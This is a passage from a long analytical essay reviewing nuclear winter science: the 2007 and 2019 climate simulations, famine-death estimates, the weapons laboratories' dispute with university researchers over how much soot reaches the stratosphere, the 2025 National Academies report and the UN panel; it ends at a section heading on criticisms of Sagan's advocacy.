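In their simulation of the war between the United States and Russia, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov released 150 Tg of smoke over the two countries during one week in May. Global average sunlight at the ground fell by as much as 100 watts per square metre. The global average temperature dropped by 7 to 8 °C, stayed there for years, and was still 4 °C below normal after a decade. By comparison, the world was about 5 °C colder than today during the last ice age. Rain and snow decreased by about 45 percent.

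In the simulation, nightly minimum temperatures stayed below freezing for more than a year in Iowa and more than two years in Ukraine. Earlier work on food had assumed a single year without harvests, but the researchers thought the gap would last many years.

A war that produced 50 Tg of soot would cool the planet a little less than half as much, for about as long. The researchers thought this cooling too mild to count as a "winter", but still unprecedented.

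*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the 150 Tg case in a newer model with 66 layers, reaching 140 kilometres. Robock and Toon were among the co-authors, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, paid for the work. In the new model, soot particles could collide and stick together. Within two years they grew to about ten times the size used in ModelE, and larger particles fall faster. The soot dropped to 37 percent of its initial amount in 3.5 years, compared with 4.6 in ModelE, and less than 2 Tg was left after ten years.

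Both models reached a peak cooling of nearly 9 °C, and the newer one was 1 to 2 °C colder from the second year to the fifth. In Iowa, the nightly minimum rose above freezing only once in 730 days. In the second summer, average temperatures were below freezing as far south as northern Texas. The Asian summer monsoon failed for at least seven years. Recovery was faster than in ModelE. Sunlight returned to normal after about ten years, although the world stayed 0.5 to 1 °C colder for up to 15 years.

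The agreement between the models is evidence that 150 Tg of soot would cause a nuclear winter, but not that a war would produce that much, because both teams started with the same mass of soot at the same height in the same week of May. Some of the close match may also be luck. The 2007 paper treated its soot as mixed with dust and other smoke, with an absorption cross-section of 2 square metres per gram, while the 2019 paper used pure soot, with a cross-section of about 5.5. By absorption alone, the 150 Tg in the 2007 paper was equivalent to only about 55 Tg in the 2019 paper. But surface temperatures in the newer model responded less to each watt of lost sunlight, which partly offset the difference in absorption.

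The war assumed to produce 150 Tg of smoke also changed. The 2007 scenario used the entire global arsenal, about 5,000 megatons. The 2019 scenario used 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, or 440 megatons. Toon and others had estimated that these warheads would produce 180 Tg if they fell on cities, and Coupe and colleagues rounded the figure down to 150. A tenfold drop in the explosive power needed for the same smoke is possible, because the amount of smoke depends on how much of a city burns and not directly on megatons. Still, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov called the total amount of smoke the greatest uncertainty in their work, and the 1990 estimates they relied on ranged from 20 to 290 Tg.

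### Comparing like with like

The global averages in the newer studies cannot be compared directly with the TTAPS figures, which describe a planet made only of land. Oceans cover about 71 percent of the Earth and cool much less. If all the land cooled by 30 °C and the sea not at all, the global average would fall by 0.29 × 30, or about 9 °C. A global cooling of 7 to 8 °C is therefore not a quarter of the cooling Sagan described. The table lists the two kinds of figure separately.

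| Estimate | Smoke or soot | What the figure covers | Cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Land** | | | | |
| 1983, TTAPS baseline | About 225 Tg, plus dust | Planet of land only | 30 to 35 °C | Months; the run covered 300 days |
| 1986, nuclear autumn | About 180 Tg | Northern mid-latitude land, July | About 12 °C | Only the first weeks simulated |
| 1990, TTAPS authors' review | 20 to 290 Tg | Land | Less than in 1983 | Review of earlier work |
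| 2007, United States and Russia | 150 Tg | Large parts of North America and Eurasia, summer | Over 20 °C and over 30 °C | Freezing nights for one to two years or more |
| 2019, United States and Russia | 150 Tg | Interiors of North America and Eurasia, summer | 20 °C or more | Up to three summers |
| **Whole globe** | | | | |
| 2007, India and Pakistan | 5 Tg | Global average | 1.25 °C | 0.5 °C left after ten years |
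| 2007, United States and Russia | 150 Tg | Global average | 7 to 8 °C | 4 °C left after ten years |
| 2019, United States and Russia | 150 Tg | Global average | Nearly 9 °C at the peak | 0.5 to 1 °C left for up to 15 years |

In continental interiors, summers in the modern models are about as cold as TTAPS expected after its rough correction for the oceans, which gave a cooling of 21 to 25 °C. They are much colder than in the nuclear autumn estimate, though that estimate is an average that includes coasts. The large change since the 1980s is that the newer models have the cold lasting through several growing seasons.

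Toon, Robock and Turco wrote in Physics Today in 2008 that modern models had confirmed the predictions of the 1980s, which had if anything been too mild. This is right about how long the cold would last, but harder to defend for how much the land would cool, since the new estimates exceed the 30 to 35 °C drop predicted in 1983 only in parts of Eurasia.

Robock and Toon's case therefore depends on soot staying in the atmosphere for years. If rain removed it within weeks, the result would be something like the nuclear autumn, however the model represented the ocean.

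### Smoke that researchers have watched rise

When TTAPS appeared, nobody had tracked a cloud of smoke as it warmed in sunlight and rose, but scientists have since observed this in several wildfires. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia put a few tenths of a teragram of smoke about 12 kilometres up. According to Coupe and colleagues, the smoke absorbed enough sunlight to heat the air by about 7 °C and climbed above 20 kilometres within a few weeks. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose even higher.

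Only a few percent of the Canadian smoke was soot. If the fires put up 0.3 Tg of smoke and 3 percent of it was soot, that is 0.009 Tg of soot, and the India-Pakistan war would put up over 500 times as much. The wildfires confirm that sunlight can lift smoke through the stratosphere, even when little of it is black. But their effect on the climate was too small to confirm the one predicted for a war, and they can't show that smoke from a city would reach 12 kilometres in the first place.

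Robock, Oman and Stenchikov had thin evidence that firestorms send smoke into the upper atmosphere. They wrote that observers had seen this happen over San Francisco in 1906 and Dresden in 1945, citing a magazine article by the novelist Jack London for San Francisco and Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five* for Dresden. Both men were there, but neither could measure how high the smoke rose.

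A well-known counterexample is the smoke from the oil wells that burned in Kuwait in 1991, which did not climb into the stratosphere. Stenchikov and others simulated such plumes in detail and concluded that each was small enough for the surrounding air to dilute it before the sun could lift it. They argued that a burning city would produce a much larger mass of smoke that stayed concentrated. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the size of the fire determines whether its smoke reaches the stratosphere.

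### How the famine deaths were counted

A 2022 study led by Lili Xia of Rutgers estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cause more than five billion deaths from famine. This estimate, the most quoted number in the modern case for nuclear winter, comes from a chain of models and several assumptions about how people would behave.

Xia's team fed temperature, rainfall and sunlight from the climate simulations into a model of maize, rice, soybean and spring wheat, and used a separate model for ocean fish. They converted the losses into calories for each country, assuming that other crops would suffer as much as the four simulated. They also assumed that people would eat all the stored food in the first year, that countries would stop trading food, and that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock.

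The team estimated starvation deaths from the food remaining in the second year. It assumed that each country would feed as many people as it could at an average of 1,911 kilocalories a day, and that everyone else would get nothing and die. In the 5 Tg war, 27 million people died in the attacks and 255 million were without food by the end of the second year. In the 150 Tg war, 360 million died in the attacks and 5.3 billion were without food by the end of the second year, out of a population of 6.7 billion.

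For the smaller wars, the number of people left without food depends heavily on trade. In the largest India-Pakistan war the team studied, at 47 Tg, 2.5 billion people went without food if trade stopped and half the animal feed still went to animals. With the same climate, there would be enough for everybody if the world shared its food equally, ate all the grain now fed to animals and wasted no food at home.

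In the largest war scenario, global food calories fell by 77 percent, so sharing the remaining food could not save most people. The world's food supply in 2010 was about 2,855 kilocalories per person per day. The remaining 23 percent would be about 660, enough to keep roughly a third of the population at 1,911 kilocalories a day. Even if the assumptions about trade or livestock were far off, billions of people would still lack food, provided the 150 Tg of soot reached the stratosphere.

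The team left out much that could raise or lower the count. They did not subtract people killed in the war itself, or allow for hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that grow without light. They also ignored the loss of fuel, fertiliser, machinery and workers, which would make farming harder even in good weather.

A different group of modellers, including Robock, used several crop models to study the 5 Tg war. They found that production of the four main crops would fall by about 12 percent in a single year, four times the largest drop on record. Reserves and trade could cover most of the first year's loss, but the losses would continue. By the fifth year, 71 countries with a total of 1.3 billion people would have over 20 percent less maize and wheat. Five such harvests in a row could be fatal for people who already spend most of their income on food.

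These results do not revive the claim that humanity might die out. Robock and colleagues expect Argentina, Australia and New Zealand to be able to feed their present populations even after the largest war, though they also expect boatloads of hungry people to head south. Coupe and colleagues compared their war with the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs and judged the asteroid far more extreme. The asteroid put tens of thousands of teragrams of soot into the air, compared with 150 teragrams in their war.

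### Ozone loss from hot soot

Crutzen and Birks had expected the clouds from smaller warheads to destroy little ozone. In the modern models, the soot destroys ozone whatever the size of the bombs, because it heats the stratosphere by more than 50 °C, even in the 5 Tg war. The heat speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. It also warms the cold boundary that normally keeps water vapour out of the stratosphere, and the extra vapour destroys more ozone.

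As Sagan had warned, ultraviolet light would grow strong once the smoke thinned. Crops that survived the cold could then be exposed to it just when farmers hoped for better harvests. The famine study did not include the effect of this light on crops.

The newest result suggests that where a nuclear war happens matters as much as its size. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports on work that Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented in Vienna in May 2026. Zhuo's team compared 5 Tg of soot from a war between India and Pakistan with 16 Tg from one between the United States and Russia, and included organic carbon and other pollutants. Air rises more strongly in the tropics, so the smaller amount of soot went higher, stayed longer and did more damage to the ozone layer. Ozone losses were greatest over the poles, but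 ultraviolet light could increase by up to 30 percent even in the tropics.

The superpower war in this comparison is a small one, with 16 Tg of soot, about a tenth of the amount in the standard American-Russian case. The finding therefore does not mean that a regional war would harm the ozone layer as much as an all-out one. It also comes from a single model, but it weakens the assumption that wars can be ranked by the harm they would do using soot mass alone.

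### The case as its holders put it in 2025 and 2026

Robock, Oman and Stenchikov concluded in 2007, as Sagan had in 1983, that a full-scale nuclear attack would be suicide for the attacker. They proposed that the United States and Russia immediately cut their arsenals to the size of those of Britain, France and China, then a few hundred weapons each. These cuts would only reduce the danger, since the scientists' own regional study found that 100 small bombs dropped on cities would be enough to cool the world for a decade. They acknowledged this, writing that only disarmament would remove the danger completely.

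Toon and Robock set out their case for general readers in *Earth in Flames* (2025). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter why study it now* (2026) introduced an interview with them about the book, which compares the fate of the dinosaurs with possible human extinction. The editors also raised the concern that scientists who describe a limited war that would not cause a nuclear winter might make such a war look more acceptable. The 2007 work partly avoids this problem because even the smallest war it studied would do serious harm. But a study that found a regional war harmless would raise the problem directly, and researchers could hardly suppress the result.

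Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, put the deaths from famine after the largest war at about 6 billion. That is higher than the 2022 figure, probably because the same share of today's larger population comes to about 6 billion. They want Congress to require the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which models mainly blast and some fallout, to include fires and climate. They also consider it settled that a nuclear war could have severe environmental effects, and wrote that the remaining question is how to model them better. Many of their critics would accept that such effects are possible but dispute how likely they are. The National Academies' 2025 report left much of that dispute open. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, presented the report under a headline about divided scientists. A United Nations panel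 is due to publish its own study in 2027.

Toon gave a more guarded account of the evidence in the abstract for a lecture at Stanford University on 13 October 2026, posted by the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) as *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He wrote that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, a number he called relatively easy to compute. The collapse of farming and society could kill ten times as many, but he called that number difficult to predict. He listed the steps that still need work, including the choice of targets, the fuel in them, the smoke they produce, how it rises and how rain removes it. Satellites can now measure the volume of buildings around the world, which should improve the fuel estimates, and aircraft have sampled wildfire smoke. But nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings,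 and according to Toon no federal agency has set up a programme to do so.

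## The dispute over how much soot reaches the stratosphere

Toon's list of unfinished steps covers most of what now divides the researchers. Scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories and their critics at universities largely agree on what 5 Tg of soot would do to the climate if it started 9 to 13 kilometres up, but they disagree about whether a war between India and Pakistan would put that much soot that high.

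### Seven numbers multiplied together

The amount of soot that ends up in the stratosphere is the product of seven numbers:

soot in the stratosphere = weapons × area burned per weapon × fuel loading × share of the fuel that burns × soot yield × share left after rain × share that reaches the stratosphere

Fuel loading is the mass of burnable material per unit of ground, and soot yield is the share of the burned fuel that turns into soot. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares how the two sides of the soot dispute treat these quantities for a war fought with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs. To represent the side that predicts severe effects, Hess used a 2014 study by Michael Mills and colleagues, who started with the same 5 Tg of soot as Robock's group.

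Mills's group assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that rain would remove 20 percent of the soot on its way up. In their climate model, 60 to 70 percent of the soot then reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. Toon's team supplied the fuel estimates, which ranged from 12.6 to 94.5 grams per square centimetre for the main urban targets in the two countries.

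The severe case below uses these values, with a fuel loading of 30 grams. The 80 percent share burned and the 2 percent soot yield are illustrative, and they bring the total to 5 Tg before the last step. Of the other two columns, one cuts each of the last five factors by 30 percent and the other cuts each by half.

| Factor | Severe case | Five factors cut by 30% | Five factors halved |
|---|---|---|---|
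| Weapons | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Area burned per weapon | 13 km² | 13 km² | 13 km² |
| Fuel loading | 30 g/cm² | 21 g/cm² | 15 g/cm² |
| Share of the fuel that burns | 80% | 56% | 40% |
| Soot yield | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Share left after rain | 80% | 56% | 40% |
| Share that reaches the stratosphere | 65% | 46% | 33% |
| **Soot in the stratosphere** | **3.2 Tg** | **0.5 Tg** | **0.1 Tg** |

One gram per square centimetre is 10,000 tonnes per square kilometre, so the burned areas in the severe case hold 390 Tg of fuel. Fires consume 312 Tg of it and produce 6.2 Tg of soot, of which 5 Tg survives the rain and 3.2 Tg reaches the stratosphere. Halving one of the five factors in this calculation would reduce that to 1.6 Tg, and halving all five would reduce it to 0.1 Tg.

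The Australian wildfires of 2019–20 put 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, of which 2.5 percent, or about 0.02 Tg, was soot, according to *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025). The severe case has more than 140 times as much soot as the fires, and the last column has only four or five times as much.

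The errors could also make the estimate too low. Three of the factors are shares that cannot exceed 100 percent, so a higher total would come mostly from more fuel, a higher soot yield or more weapons. Hess cites a 2019 estimate by Toon and others that a war in which India used 100 weapons and Pakistan 150 could send 16 to 36 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere.

The factors also affect one another, but multiplying them treats them as independent. Denser fuel makes a hotter fire, and a hotter fire lifts its smoke higher. But a fire in very dense fuel can use up the oxygen around it, which slows the burning and limits the soot. The two sides weigh these effects differently.

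### A simulated fire in a suburb of Atlanta

Mills's group assumed the smoke would rise to between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres, based on a large wildfire in Alberta in 2001 and simulations of the Hamburg firestorm. A team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons, tried to calculate the height instead. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball, the fires it started and the rising smoke. They then fed the soot into the same climate model Mills's group had used.

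Hess reports that the team was reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target because it worked at a weapons laboratory. It used a generic suburb of Atlanta, for which it had data on buildings and vegetation. The simulated bomb exploded 324 metres above an area of 10 by 10 kilometres and started fires at 400,000 points, which merged into one mass fire. In the model, whole buildings burned only if they were made of wood. The team had looked at Indian and Pakistani cities on Google Earth and concluded that the cities were mostly concrete.

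The team ran versions with and without rubble. In the rubble version, collapsed buildings smothered the fire in the centre and left a ring of flames around it. The team focused on the version without rubble as the worst case.

The hundred fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below 5 Tg, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres. Most of it was below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78 percent within two months. Effects on global temperature stood out from normal variation only in the first five years and were strongest in the far north. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter, and Reisner and colleagues judged that such a war was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling.

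They also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed where Mills's group had put it, and the cooling was similar to that in the earlier studies. The soot's mass took 8.4 years to drop to about 37 percent of its starting value, compared with 4.2 years when the team used the heights from its own fire simulation. So the disagreement between the two sides does not come from their climate models.

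### The objections of Robock, Toon and Bardeen

Hess summarises a 2019 comment in which Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen objected mainly to the amount of fuel in the study. They calculated that the suburb held only 0.14 grams per square centimetre in the 13 square kilometres around the target, and 0.91 grams across the whole simulated area. That was less than a tenth of the loading in any of the 100 Indian and Pakistani urban areas in their own studies.

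According to criteria drawn from the mass fires of the Second World War, a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings alight at the same time, and winds below 3.6 metres per second. The critics regarded a firestorm as the real worst case and argued that the Los Alamos results were hard to interpret until the team had shown that its model could produce one.

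They also objected to the simulation's weather and length. The team had assumed dry, stable air, but in moist air, water vapour condenses as the plume rises and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. The simulation covered 40 minutes, while the fires at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours.

In *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues tested the point about weather with a different fire model. They simulated fires about the size that 15-kiloton and 100-kiloton bombs would start, and varied the wind, humidity and stability of the air. Moisture had the largest effect and made the smoke rise higher, while faster winds and more stable air kept it lower. A simulation that assumes dry, stable air therefore tends to keep the smoke low, as the critics had said.

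Toon was one of the co-authors, so the study was not an independent check. The model also had important gaps. Rain did not remove any smoke and the fire never ran short of oxygen, both of which would exaggerate the amount of smoke aloft. But sunlight did not heat the smoke, and the simulated fuel was logging debris at 1.3 grams per square centimetre, much less than a city would hold. Both of these would understate the amount.

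### The Los Alamos rejoinder

The Los Alamos team replied in the same journal with two new simulations that used more fuel (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019, *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*). Raising the fuel loading from about 1 gram per square centimetre to 4 grams, the criterion for a firestorm, roughly doubled the soot. Raising it to 72 grams, near the top of Toon's range, increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire could not draw in enough air to burn the extra fuel.

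They conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani cities, where concrete dominates. The blast would knock down many concrete buildings, and the rubble would hinder the fire. They thought a short simulation was appropriate because paper and other fine fuels burn first and most strongly, so most of the soot that can rise high is released early. Furniture and other thick fuels smoulder for longer but send up less soot. They agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research, but warned that the clouds that lift smoke could also rain out more of it than the 20 percent Mills's group had assumed.

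Published accounts disagree even on the surface wind in the study by Reisner and colleagues, who gave it as 2.4 metres per second, slow enough for a firestorm. Redfern and colleagues put it at 6 metres per second, which is too fast for one.

The team also said it had deliberately overstated the soot by assuming that all the burned fuel turned into soot. Judging by measurements of burning vegetation, the overstatement was tenfold to a hundredfold. Even with the densest fuel, correcting for it reduces the total from about 22 Tg (six times 3.7 Tg) to between 0.2 and 2.2 Tg.

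That estimate depends on 40 minutes of simulation being enough. At 0.91 grams per square centimetre, the simulated area held about 0.91 Tg of fuel, and each fire made only about 0.037 Tg of soot. Since the team turned all the burned fuel into soot, well under a tenth of the fuel can have burned before the simulation stopped. The severe studies reached a similar total with far more fuel burning and a small share of it turning into soot. The Los Alamos estimate would be too low if the remaining fuel in a real city burned fiercely over the next several hours, but it might be about right if that fuel only smouldered.

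In 2018 the team called significant cooling highly unlikely. A year later it wrote that researchers had to fill critical gaps before anyone could meaningfully assess the probability of nuclear winter. The later statement fits the evidence better, and it applies to both sides of the dispute.

### Does a modern city make a firestorm?

Hiroshima was built largely of wood, and a firestorm formed there within hours. None formed at Nagasaki, probably because of the hilly terrain. Two cities are too few to show how often nuclear weapons would start firestorms in a modern war, and most buildings today differ from those in either city in 1945.

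Jon Reisner said in a 2019 seminar that recent simulations had not produced a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton bomb. That could mean that modern cities do not burn this way or, as critics complained, that the model cannot produce a firestorm anywhere.

The Hamburg firestorm is the best known and the natural test for a fire model, but it cannot yet be a clean test because the amount of fuel in the city is disputed. Hess gives Toon's estimate of 12 to 47 grams of wood per square centimetre, depending on how densely built each block was. Redfern and colleagues note that a 1986 simulation of the same fire used about 2.6 grams, which is below the threshold for a firestorm. Some of the gap may come from averaging over different areas, since a block holds more fuel per square centimetre than a district that includes streets and squares.

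### Livermore's answer

Wagman and colleagues (2020) at the Livermore laboratory varied the fuel in their simulations for *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated individual fire plumes with a weather model and then put the resulting soot into a global climate model.

When the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, rain and other processes quickly removed the soot from the lower atmosphere, and the global climate did not change. When 100 fires burned 16 grams per square centimetre at the same time, in conditions like those in historical firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface. ZME Science, a popular science site, reported the cooling as 1 to 1.5 °C, about three times the effect of the Pinatubo eruption. That range includes the 1.25 °C that Robock's group found in 2007. But the loss of sunlight lasted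 about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies.

| Study | Fuel | Where the soot went | Effect on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues (2014) | 12.6 to 94.5 g/cm² present | 5 Tg placed at 9 to 13.5 km | Severe cooling for more than a decade |
| Los Alamos (2018) | 0.91 g/cm² present, by its critics' count | About 3.7 Tg, mostly below 12 km | Small, for up to 5 years |
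| Livermore (2020), sparse fuel | 1 g/cm² burned | Stayed in the troposphere | None globally |
| Livermore (2020), dense fuel | 16 g/cm² burned | Reached the stratosphere | Cooling, with sunlight reduced for about 4 years |

The Livermore result greatly narrows the dispute. Livermore also found almost no cooling when it assumed about as little fuel as Los Alamos had, but it found serious cooling with a fuel loading near the low end of Toon's range. Both earlier results could therefore be right for the fuel each team assumed.

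The Livermore figure of 16 grams, however, counts only fuel that burns, while Toon's estimates count all the fuel present. A concrete city might hold 20 grams per square centimetre in furniture, floors and wiring, but if rubble buried three-quarters of it, only 5 grams would burn. That is between the two Livermore cases, so the plume might or might not reach the stratosphere. The Livermore team also assumed 100 firestorms at once, and described the size of the cooling as very uncertain because of doubts about the make-up of the smoke.

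### Soot that starts high does not all stay there

The seventh factor has become less certain too. Cheung and colleagues, at two Canadian universities, ran a climate model that nobody had used to study nuclear war before. They put between 12 and 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia at the usual height, in the first week of January. In every run, more than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. When they put in 12 Tg, at most 2.0 Tg was above that height at any one time. When they put in 24 Tg, the maximum was 5.2 Tg. Doubling the soot more than doubled the amount that lasted, because thicker soot heats itself more strongly.

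The results bear on the claim that 60 to 70 percent of the soot reaches the stratosphere, but the two numbers measure slightly different things. The stratosphere over Russia and the northern United States begins well below 15 kilometres. The simulated war also took place in January, and Malone's group had found that less smoke survives a winter war. The model represents the stratosphere coarsely and does not simulate its chemistry.

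The global average temperature was 0.6 °C below normal in years 6 to 15 after 24 Tg, and 0.2 °C below normal after 12 Tg. In the first summer after 12 Tg, however, the world was about 0.4 °C warmer than normal from June to August, because the heated air above sent more infrared radiation down to the ground. The team had expected steady cooling and wants other groups to check the result with their own models.

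Most new research still starts by assuming the mass and height of the soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) builds on simulations with 5 Tg and 150 Tg of soot. In the larger case, ozone losses peak at about 75 percent worldwide once the soot begins to clear. Zhuo's comparison of regional and superpower wars, presented the same year, also started from fixed amounts.

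Neither laboratory simulated a war between the United States and Russia. The 150 Tg estimate for that war is based on 4,400 warheads. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 Tg, or about 34 Tg if only half of them hit cities. The 2007 results for 50 Tg suggest that a war of that size would still be a climatic disaster if the soot rose high enough.

### The National Academies' report of 2025

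Congress asked for an independent review in its defence authorisation law for 2021, and the National Academies published it on 25 June 2025. The committee first used classified information to examine the government's models of the particles that explosions and fires would release, then reviewed the unclassified science, from the choice of targets to the effects on society. Congress left radioactive fallout out of the task, which Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist on the committee, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was a major limitation. She also said the work had made her realise how much depends on rising smoke and on the fuel where the bombs fall.

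The committee described four wars for future modellers to use:

- A large strategic exchange between major nuclear powers, with 2,000 warheads.
- A moderate strategic exchange, with 400.
- A small exchange between regional powers, with 150.
- A single detonation.

It assumed that a country would use about half its weapons and hold the rest in reserve against other enemies. It noted that many earlier studies had simulated wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer match the world's arsenals.

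The committee described its job as evaluating existing research and identifying what was missing. It did not simulate these wars or say what each would do to the climate. It thought the gaps ruled out precise answers, since each step from the explosions to the effect on crops adds to the uncertainty of the steps before it. The seven-factor product shows the same effect on a small scale.

The committee considered climate models relatively sound and found the greatest uncertainty in fires and emissions, and in ecosystem services and human behaviour. Past city fires may be poor guides because building materials and safety standards have changed. A blast can put out flames or scatter smouldering debris that starts new fires. Nobody knows how well firefighters could work in a wrecked city. The ratio of soot to organic carbon is highly uncertain, and the committee called the removal of particles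 by rain a major unknown.

The National Research Council faced the same choice in 1984 and published numbers. The 2025 committee's decision not to do so was defensible, since it had no validated fire model with which to choose between Los Alamos and Rutgers. But its report gives readers no estimate, not even a range, for judging whether 150 bombs on cities would cause a famine.

Ross, a historian writing in *Arms Control Today*, called the report comprehensive but cautious, and noted that the committee avoided ranking the studies by credibility. The university scientists can cite the report's statement that soot could disrupt the climate worldwide, and the laboratories can cite its long list of unknowns.

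### Do the findings follow the institutions?

Ross argues that scientists' positions in the dispute tend to match where they work. Those at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that a nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design the weapons have generally doubted it. The laboratories gain from spending on weapons, and the case for some of that spending is weaker if a first strike would be as suicidal as Sagan argued.

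Ross cites the behavior of laboratory scientists as evidence for the charge. They call their colleagues "the nuclear winter community", as though they did not belong to it, and do not design studies with them. In September 2023 Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, told the Academies' committee that scientists should be even-handed, and suggested that other countries were less open to science than the United States. Ross replied that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had taken nuclear winter more seriously than the Reagan administration had, and that preferring moderate estimates to severe ones, whatever the observations show, is itself a bias.

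The pattern has exceptions. The most important is the Livermore study, which came from a weapons laboratory and was funded by the agency that oversees the weapons, yet found serious cooling when enough fuel burned. Los Alamos itself published the run in which 5 Tg of high-altitude soot reproduced its critics' results. In the 1980s, Malone's group at the same laboratory showed that heated smoke would last longer than earlier models had assumed. Reisner gave his 2019 seminar at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a civilian centre, and Hess reports that he asked researchers there for help in reducing the uncertainties, which is some evidence against the claim that the laboratories do not want to collaborate.

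Robock and Toon, on the other side, campaign for disarmament. Ross accepts that neither side's work was politically neutral and that criticism of the university scientists is not always dubious. An accusation of vested interest is no stronger against one side than the other unless the accuser identifies a specific error, and Ross does not identify one in the Los Alamos calculations.

Interests can still influence which questions a team asks. A weapons laboratory may choose a concrete suburb as its example, and a disarmament advocate may choose a firestorm. Either choice can be reasonable, but it can decide the result before anyone runs the model. Readers should therefore look hardest at the inputs, especially the fuel and the length of the fire, and at whether a team ran the case its critics think most likely. On that test the 2019 rejoinder did better than the 2018 paper, since it at least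 included runs with higher fuel loadings.

### What would settle it

The cheapest way to get evidence would be to survey fuel on the ground, since satellites cannot show what is inside buildings. Hess recommends visiting buildings to record cladding, insulation and contents. If surveys showed that Indian and Pakistani cities would burn about 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, both laboratories' results would point to a small effect. At 16 grams or more, Livermore's results would point to serious cooling.

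Surveys cannot show how much of the fuel would burn, so researchers also need to measure fires. They can test whether small samples of modern building materials ignite, though it is hard to scale up from a sample to a street. Aircraft could fly through the smoke of real urban fires to measure how much soot and organic carbon it contains. Tests with rubble would help check the strongest Los Alamos argument, that collapsed concrete smothers fires. No experiment can reproduce a burning city with hundreds of thousands of ignition points, so researchers will still need models to get from test results to a whole city.

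The National Academies proposed that American agencies sponsor a series of model comparisons, like those climate scientists use to study global warming. Every team simulates the same case, so differences in the results show which assumptions matter. The obvious first case is to run both the Los Alamos and the Livermore fire models on one city, with the same fuel, weather and duration. The committee also wanted climate modellers to try a range of soot heights and amounts, since most have used one standard height. It did not rank its recommendations, and called the length of the list "daunting".

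The committee wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, to assemble the war scenarios and coordinate the mapping of urban fuel. The agency has access to classified information about weapons and targets, but Ross questions its interests. Schiff objects in a personal newsletter, *Nuclear Winter Update*, that governments will reduce their arsenals only if every nuclear-armed state trusts the science. Schiff thinks this requires open, international research, which the committee's approach would not allow.

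The United Nations has its own panel, which the General Assembly created on 24 December 2024. According to Ross, China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), from the UN's disarmament office, lists 21 experts in seven fields, from atmospheric science to economics, who serve in a personal capacity. Their task includes radiation, which the American committee had to leave out. Schiff counts four members from the United States, two from Britain, one from China and none from Russia, India, Pakistan or any other nuclear-armed state, although the panel will assess wars those countries might fight.

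Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments and campaigners in New York on 30 April 2026. The panel also had a session scheduled in Geneva that September. In November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, described the panel's work as still under way. The panel must report to the General Assembly in 2027.

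The panel will also face questions about its members' interests. At its first meeting, The Japan Times reported, deputy co-chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, told reporters that the panel hoped to show through science that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race. That goes beyond the findings of Robock's group, which expects several southern countries to be able to feed themselves even after the largest war. Tomonaga spoke before the panel had done its work, and weapons laboratories could cite his remark as easily as Ross cites Dubey's.

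## The charge that advocacy outran the evidence

Long before Tomonaga's remark, critics accused Sagan of campaigning on nuclear winter before the evidence supported it. Russell Seitz, then a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made this case in a 1986 essay, which he later reposted on his website as part of *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*. He wrote that environmental concern and the politics of disarmament had driven some scientists into "an unholy alliance with Madison Avenue", meaning the advertising industry. S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who debated Sagan on television, called the theory "politics disguised as science" in a retrospective for the Independent Institute, a think tank. The novelist Michael Crichton called it "a meaningless formula, tricked out with bad science, for policy ends" in *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a 2003 lecture at the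 California Institute of Technology.

These critics complained about timing, publicity, modelling and policy, and a good answer to one complaint may not answer another. The dates settle the complaint about timing, but judging whether Sagan overclaimed requires comparing his words with what scientists knew when he spoke.

### Publicity before publication

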